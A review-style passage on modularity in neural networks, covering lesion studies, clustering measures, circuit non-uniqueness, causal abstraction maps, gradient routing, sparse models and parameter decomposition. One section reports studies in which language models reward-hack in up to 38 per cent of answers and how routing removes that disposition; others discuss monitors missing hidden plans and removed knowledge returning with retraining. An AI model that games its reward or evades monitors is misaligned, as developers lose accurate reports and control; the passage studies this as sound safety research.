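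Bullinaria also reports that even in a large, fully distributed network, damage throughout the network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones. Frequency and regularity both protect an item from damage, and different kinds of damage can affect the two protections differently.

Comparing lesions of different severity can also make a single shared resource look like separate modules. Suppose that light damage reduces a model's accuracy to 90 per cent on planning and 70 per cent on arithmetic, while heavy damage reduces it to 30 and 50 per cent. The model scores higher on planning than on arithmetic after light damage, and lower after heavy damage. Both tasks could still depend on one resource, with planning requiring more of it, because the lightly damaged model is better at both. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to show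 that the model is better at planning after one lesion than after the other, and that the reverse is true for arithmetic.

### A microprocessor and three games

Plaut's network produced a double dissociation without having modules. The microprocessor that Fakhar and Hilgetag cite as a warning does have modules, but lesions failed to reveal them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a simulation of the MOS 6502, an early home-computer chip that engineers understand completely. The simulated chip has 3,510 transistors, organised into parts such as registers, which store numbers, and a unit that does arithmetic.

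The chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall with any one of 1,565 transistors disabled. Disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three from starting. The remaining few hundred included some that only one game needed. A neuroscientist might have concluded that some of these were specific to Donkey Kong, but they did simple jobs such as helping to add two digits.

The lesions were perfectly precise and no self-repair confused the results, but the chip's functions are not divided up by game. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a game. A language model's performance on "planning" or "coding" may similarly depend on many simpler operations that do not correspond to either label. If so, a component that seems necessary only for planning could be performing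 an operation as general as addition.

They also doubt that even a correct map would explain how the system works. Disabling the whole graphics chip would presumably show that it handles graphics, but not how it produces a picture.

### What a dissociation can still support

In *Double Dissociation*, Davies (2010) defends the use of dissociations by arguing that they were never meant to prove anything on their own. Researchers infer the explanation that best fits all the evidence rather than deducing theories from data. Separate modules are one possible explanation of a double dissociation, and networks like Plaut's provide others. A double dissociation can therefore still support one theory over another, particularly if the two lesions are in different places, as the original definition required.

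Davies also separates two easily confused questions: whether a function depends on only one area, and whether that area serves only that function. Experiments on rats in the 1920s and 1930s show that the answers can differ. Only injury to one particular visual area of the cortex abolished a habit based on brightness. Injury to that area also abolished the rats' memory of a maze, as did an injury of equal size anywhere else in the cortex, so the area was not dedicated to the brightness habit.

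The psychologist Nick Chater is less optimistic than Davies about double dissociation. He concludes that in general it can't reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits. In practice the two positions are close, because both require other evidence to infer a module.

In a neural network, that evidence can come from a mechanism that explains the dissociation and predicts something new. For instance, if Plaut's crossed deficits arise because abstract words have fewer aspects of meaning than concrete ones, giving both the same number should weaken the deficits. The mechanism in the Sokoban network has been better tested. Clearing the memory of its path channels did more harm than clearing the other channels. Researchers found stronger evidence for the path channels' role when they worked out how these channels extend a route and used this to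 correct failures on larger levels.

### Measuring modularity directly

Instead of damaging a network and inferring its modules, researchers can look for groups in its connections. Filan and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, treated each neuron as a point and each weight as a link. A clustering algorithm divided the neurons into four groups, and the researchers scored the division by its n-cut:

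n-cut = the sum over groups of (weight of the links that leave the group / weight of all the links its neurons have).

A lower n-cut means clearer groups. If 20 per cent of the link weight leaves each of four groups, the n-cut is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. A random division into four equal groups would score about 3, because three-quarters of each group's link weight would leave it.

The researchers trained ten networks on each dataset with dropout and ten without it, and pruned their connections. They then shuffled the weights 320 times to see what scores would arise by chance. The pruned networks often had clearer groups than all 320 shuffled versions, but Filan and colleagues called them "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Their follow-up, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), also reports that trained networks often divide into groups more clearly than networks with random weights.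 Training seems to encourage some modularity, but not enough to expect neat boundaries between groups.

These scores also describe wiring, which can be a poor guide to function. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) groups units by how similar they are and scores the result with another measure from graph theory:

Q = share of links inside groups − share expected if the links were random.

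Modularity as measured by the score Q differs from what an engineer means by a modular system. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) tested Q and similar measures on networks whose tasks had a known structure and found that Q often failed to detect it. In a densely connected network, Q was 0 for every number of groups tried. A network best described as a single group could also have nearly the same wiring as one best described as many separate units.

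Csordás and colleagues (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, use weight masks to identify the weights that each function relies on. A weight mask is a set of switches, one for each weight, that training can turn on or off while the weights stay fixed. A researcher can fit one mask for addition and another for multiplication, then count the weights that both masks keep. Suppose each mask keeps 1,000 of 10,000 weights. Two random masks would share about 100, so an overlap of 600 would suggest that the two operations share components, and an overlap of 5 would suggest that they use separate ones.

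A small overlap between the masks for two tasks would be only limited evidence that the tasks rely on different weights, because several sets of weights may be sufficient for a task and each fit finds only one. Nam and colleagues' repeated searches for attention heads had this problem. Researchers could fit several masks for the same task, measure how much those masks overlap, and use that as a baseline for the overlap between tasks.

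The clustering results are hard to extend to large language models. The layers of a transformer share a residual stream, so almost any component can influence any later one, and there are few obvious places to divide the network. The clustering method also puts each neuron in exactly one group, which is wrong for a neuron that serves several functions through superposition. Grouping features instead of neurons might work better, but the groups would then depend on how well the features describe the network.

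### Many circuits for one behaviour

When a search finds a circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly, other circuits may do so equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

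The researchers ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates (such as AND and OR) consistent with their activations. They found 45,543 such interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that could implement it. XOR, for example, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps. The researchers tested two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network, including matches for both. Each match achieved an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, so the standard test of causal abstraction gave no basis for choosing between them.

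The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. If a circuit still works after someone adds a harmless connection, both versions are counted, though they are not rival explanations. But the two algorithms imply different intermediate steps, and removing duplicates would not resolve that difference.

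Networks that do more may also have fewer explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. They suggest that a network with more to do has to use its activations more efficiently. Language models learn far more tasks than these networks but also have far more components, and it is unknown which effect is greater.

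One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Two formulations of mechanics can describe the same motion using different quantities and make the same predictions. If an explanation lets people predict and change what a network does, it may not matter that other explanations would too. Wu, Geiger and colleagues made a similar argument in the debate over dormant pathways.

This reply works better when the goal is to turn a behaviour off, because researchers can test whether an intervention does so without knowing which explanation is correct. Showing that a model has no hidden goal requires more, because a second, equally good explanation might include one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards for such cases, including a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough, since an explanation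 is not wrong just because it needs one more neuron than its rival.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) takes this problem further. Interchange interventions need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and back again after the swap. Distributed alignment search normally uses a linear map, in effect a change of coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and some networks do appear to store information non-linearly.

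Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each input produces a different activation in every layer and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible answer. The activation then identifies the input, so the map can work like a lookup table, assigning to each activation the values the algorithm would have computed for that input, even if the network never computes them. After a swap, the map can return an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

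The experiments show that this can happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on a version of the task about Mary, John and the apple. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. Only the two largest models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps achieved perfect accuracy on models of every size before training, when their weights were random.

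In the largest model, a sufficiently complex map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, although the model only began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once training had finished. Linear maps can therefore detect something the model learns, which the most flexible maps miss because they are accurate whether or not the model has learned it.

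The choice of map also affected where a variable seemed to be. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps found the comparison results in the first two layers but did much worse in the third, while non-linear maps did almost equally well in all three. A claim that a variable is in one layer and not another may therefore depend on assuming that the network stores it linearly.

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the maps in their proof are a form of extreme overfitting, and that the proof does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. One algorithm in their experiments, which copied the first input, stayed at around 50 per cent accuracy with every kind of map. But overfitting cannot entirely explain the positive results, because the researchers measured accuracy on examples they had not used for training.

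A more practical reply is to run the same search on an untrained network. If a map scores 95 per cent on the trained network and 94 per cent on a random one, the result gives almost no evidence of what the network has learned. A score of 50 per cent on the random network would make the result much more informative. Researchers who study probes use similar controls, but they never agreed on how complex a probe should be, and Sutter and colleagues see the same dispute arising again over maps. Restricting the search to linear maps is reasonable if researchers present it as an assumption, though the search may then miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly.

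### Controlling a function without containing it

A function that shares its components with others may still have a switch. Suppose that 200 neurons in ten layers work together to produce a plan, and that all of them also serve other functions. Ablating them would damage those functions too. But if they only produce a plan when the activation along some direction exceeds 1, lowering that activation to 0 will stop the planning, even though the direction contains none of the plan.

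Function vectors appear to work by triggering a computation in later layers. Those layers may use the same components for many other tasks, but the vector could still select the intended one.

Such results don't depend on finding the one correct circuit. If adding a direction makes a model refuse a wide range of new prompts, that remains true however many circuits could explain the refusals. The same applies to an ablation that reliably stops a behaviour. But stopping a behaviour doesn't show that the model has lost the ability. The 200 neurons are still intact, and another prompt or further training might activate them by a different route. The cones of refusal directions suggest that a model can have many such routes.

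Side effects are also harder to predict when features overlap. In the two-neuron network, adding 1 along the planning direction raises the fluency reading by 0.5. Whether this matters depends on how later layers use the reading, so researchers have to test the network's other abilities directly, even if they are confident about what the direction represents.

Overlap causes more trouble for monitoring than for control. Fluency alone gives a reading of 0.5 along the planning direction, the same as a real plan at half strength. A monitor with a threshold of 0.4 will flag ordinary fluent text, and one with a threshold of 0.6 will miss the half-strength plan. Ablating the direction would remove any plan, even if nobody knew whether there was one, but would also make the text somewhat less fluent.

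## Training networks so that functions can be separated

Ordinary training adjusts every weight to improve the network's output but doesn't discourage two functions from sharing components. Developers can encourage separation by deciding in advance which weights will learn a function, limiting the number of connections, or building in specialised parts. They then know where to look for the function, but they still have to show that removing the chosen part removes that function and little else. They also have to check whether the function can form again in the remaining weights.

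### Choosing which weights learn from which data

After each prediction, backpropagation works back from the error to find how every weight should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these corrections and leave the prediction itself unchanged. If a component v feeds into several later components u, then

routed gradient at v = Σ α × (routed gradient at u) × (∂u/∂v),

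where the researcher sets α for each connection and each training example. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. Suppose that corrections of 0.3 and 0.5 reach a neuron along two connections. They normally add up to 0.8, but setting α to 0 on the second connection leaves only 0.3. Setting both to 0 means that the weights leading into the neuron learn nothing from that example.

Cloud and colleagues applied this to a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They directed what the model learned from 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they ablated those neurons, then trained the model for 32 steps on general web text to repair some of the damage, and for 20 steps on two virology texts to see whether the lost ability would return. The table shows the model's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the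 probability it gave to the correct next token. A higher loss means worse predictions.

| Text | Before ablation | After ablation | After both rounds of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Virology, not counting the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Ablation alone worsened predictions slightly more on general text than on virology, so it gave no evidence that the neurons were specific to virology. After retraining, the typical probability of a correct token was 17 per cent lower than before ablation for virology, but only 3 per cent lower for general text. Part of this gap may exist because most of the retraining used general text, which would favour general text whichever neurons were missing. Ablating 80 other neurons in the same layers and retraining in the same way would show how much of the gap this explains.

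The second row shows that the damage extended beyond the 20 chosen tokens. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They saw it more clearly in a model where they had confined learning about the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. That dimension also came to promote "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed those words. They suggest that once a region has features useful for a topic, the model also uses them on related text. This reduces the errors on that text, so there is less pressure to learn the same features elsewhere.

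Absorption matters when developers can't label all the relevant data. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove the ability to write about forests from a small model trained on children's stories. When some forest stories were unlabelled, routing removed more of the ability than discarding the labelled ones before training, but it also made the model worse at other stories. When every story was labelled, and the results were corrected for this general decline, the removal withstood retraining no better than removal by a conventional method applied after training.

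### Removing knowledge from larger models

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced the damage to other abilities. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Biology articles could update only those parts. On a random tenth of the other articles, they switched the biology parts off so that the model also learned to work without them. After they removed these parts at the end of training, the model had about as much general knowledge as an ordinary model trained with 5 per cent less computation.

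To test whether the knowledge could return, they retrained every weight on a mixture that was half biology text. The table shows how much biology text each model needed to match a model trained normally on all the data.

| How biology was removed | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, a method applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
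| Routing, then ablation | 350 | 92 million |

The ability can form again in the remaining weights, but the model has to learn it almost as if it had never seen the subject. RMU evidently suppresses most of the knowledge without removing it. The routed model's slightly weaker general ability may explain some of its resistance. Its advantage over a filtered model of equal general ability disappeared in the later stages of retraining.

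Unlabelled examples could also teach the knowledge to the rest of the network, creating a second copy from the start. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, from which they wanted to remove Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After ablation, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Larger models had less leakage, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

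Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a removable module for each subject so one model can serve users with different permissions. They score performance as the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to predict equally well. A score of 0.77 means the model predicts as well as an ordinary model that is 77 per cent of the way through training. The table gives the results for a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with four removable topics.

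| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removable modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate models trained on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt, applied after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Removing a module had almost the same effect as never training on the topic. Scores on removed topics stayed high because most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens, such as grammar and plot structure, also appears in other stories. For the same reason, a model will keep much of its performance on any removed function that depends on widely used skills.

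The researchers repeated the experiment with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Larger models lost more of a removed subject relative to an ordinary model of the same size, but they were still better at it than smaller models. When half of the training data had no labels, the score on the removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, which is further evidence of absorption.

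Nobody yet knows whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in its production models and is unsure whether it ever will. The method also requires data sorted by subject. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) proposes to avoid this requirement by grouping similar texts automatically and assigning each group its own block of parameters.

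### From subjects to goals

These experiments separate bodies of knowledge. Cloud and colleagues came closer to separating goals with a small network that moved around a 5 × 5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to go to the diamond, but most training episodes had no label showing which of the two it had reached. The network had two experts, one for each object, and a gate that set how much each expert contributed. When an episode was labeled, only the expert for the object reached could learn from it.

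After training, the researchers used the diamond expert alone. With labels available 5 per cent of the time, it did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. A network trained in the usual way, with a penalty for reaching the ghost whenever the label was available, learned to avoid ghosts in those cases and to seek them when there was no label.

Removing the ghost expert therefore removed one destination and preserved the other. But each expert received the whole grid as input and could have learned its own way of navigating. If so, the experiment separated two complete behaviours, each with its own skill and goal. That is closer to shard theory than to Wentworth's picture of a search process with a replaceable target. The result would be stronger if both destinations shared one navigation system and only the choice between them were in a removable part.

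Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. They added two sets of neurons to a language model with 8 billion parameters and froze the original weights. Training examples identified as reward hacking could update only one set, which they removed after training. The removal reduced the share of answers in which the model took an unintended shortcut from up to 38 per cent to almost none, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before training.

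In a control, both sets of neurons learned from every example. Removing one set still left the model hacking about 22 per cent of the time, so the result depended on the routing and not just on removing neurons. Ward and colleagues warn that the removable set can also learn skills needed for the intended task, which the model loses when that set is removed.

This is good evidence that routing can isolate a disposition, since the model could still solve the problems, but weaker evidence that it can isolate a goal. In some cases, what the removable neurons had learned carried over to other kinds of reward hacking in other tasks, which suggests something more general than one trick. But a set of related habits could produce the same transfer without the model representing reward as something to pursue.

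None of these experiments routes planning or inhibition, and the main obstacle may be labeling the training data. A whole article can be labeled as biology, but a model may plan for only a single word in an otherwise unplanned paragraph. If developers routed all rhyming couplets to one region as examples of planning, that region would probably also learn the vocabulary and rhythm of verse. Ablating it would then impair poetry in general, and the model could still use other regions to plan a computer program.

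### Networks with few connections

Weight sparsity needs no labels. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

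The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it when the rest of the network was fixed at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely impaired performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

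The quotation circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit's main components have 41 connections, and the other 32 lead to or from other parts of the network. Even here, deleting these components might disturb something else.

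Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.10, and the model correctly closes both. In 40 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of 0.05, so the model would wrongly close only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from their account of the circuit, then confirmed that long lists cause it in the complete model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

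For a sparse model of a given total size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but a sparse model requires 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of equal ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

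Researchers have also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar experiment on when to end a line of code with a colon worked less well.

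*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. These explanations could help researchers find a control-relevant component, but the published circuits handle short pieces of syntax and track a variable's type. Gao and colleagues suggest applying the method to refusal, deception and goal-seeking in future work. Sparsity also does nothing to keep a function in one place. The bracket circuit contained apparently redundant parts, which the researchers merged by hand, and further training could rebuild a deleted circuit from other weights.

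### Experts modelled on brain networks

*Seeing is Believing* (Liu et al., 2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training, an earlier attempt to make networks separate into parts. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the method as giving each neuron a position in space and penalising long connections, much as a brain has to limit its wiring. Neurons can also swap positions. The intended result is a set of modules that people can see in a diagram, though the method defines them by their wiring rather than by what they do.

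AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, instead choose the functions first. They divide the layers of a pretrained language model into four experts, modelled on brain networks for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. During further training on a planned sequence of data, each expert specialises and the model learns to route each token to a suitable one.

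Ablating an expert substantially lowered scores on benchmarks that require its speciality. Ablating the expert least relevant to a benchmark, such as the social expert for mathematics, raised scores. Some of these gains are hard to interpret because, on two collections of benchmarks, AlKhamissi and colleagues report the best result from removing one expert or none, which can't be lower than the complete model's score. Dividing the model into experts seems to sacrifice little ability, since the complete model did as well as comparable models or better.

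The researchers also applied the localisers that neuroscientists use on people. Most of these localisers selected units in the expected experts, but the theory-of-mind localiser selected none in the social expert, probably because it used too few examples.

The logic expert is the closest of the four to a control system, but if ablating it lowers reasoning scores, the model could have lost a skill it needs for reasoning and kept its ability to plan or hold back a response. The routing may be more relevant to control. Sending tokens to particular experts can make the model favour social over logical reasoning, so the choice of expert influences how the model approaches a problem. Ablating experts one at a time doesn't test that choice. It also doesn't show whether the other three could learn the missing speciality, because that would require retraining the model after the ablation.

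### Separating the weights of a finished network

All these methods require training that most existing models did not have. Parameter decomposition instead looks for separable parts in the weights of an already trained network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats all the weights as one long list of numbers and expresses this list as the sum of several others of the same length, called parameter components. As few of these components as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input.

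A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how this can separate functions that share every weight. With a semicolon between the rows, its weights might be

[2, 0; 0, 2] = [1, 1; 1, 1] + [1, −1; −1, 1].

On the input (1, 1), the first component gives (2, 2), the same as the full layer, and the second gives (0, 0). On (1, −1), the second gives the full output, (2, −2), and the first gives (0, 0). If the data contain only these two patterns, each input needs just one component, although each component uses all four weights. Treating the two original non-zero weights as the components would be worse, because each input would need both.

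If the data contained only (1, 0) and (0, 1), the original weights would be the better components. The division therefore depends on the inputs the researcher provides. A goal that a network pursues only in rare circumstances might not get its own component if those circumstances never occur in the data.

The first version of the method used gradients to estimate which components mattered for an input, then trained the most important ones to reproduce the network's output without the rest. Because these estimates can be wrong, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, 2025) instead predict which components an input needs and reduce the others by random amounts to check that the output is preserved. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) develops an adversarial version for language models.

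All three versions assume that a network's mechanisms combine by addition of their weights. Braun and colleagues found that this approximately held in the small networks they studied, and say that only experiments can settle whether it holds in larger ones. The network is unchanged until someone removes a component, so it keeps its abilities until then. Later training can still restore a function after its component is removed.

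Unlike gradient routing, parameter decomposition doesn't require labelled examples of planning or inhibition. The researcher has to work out what each component does after the decomposition, and can test the answer by subtracting the component from the weights.
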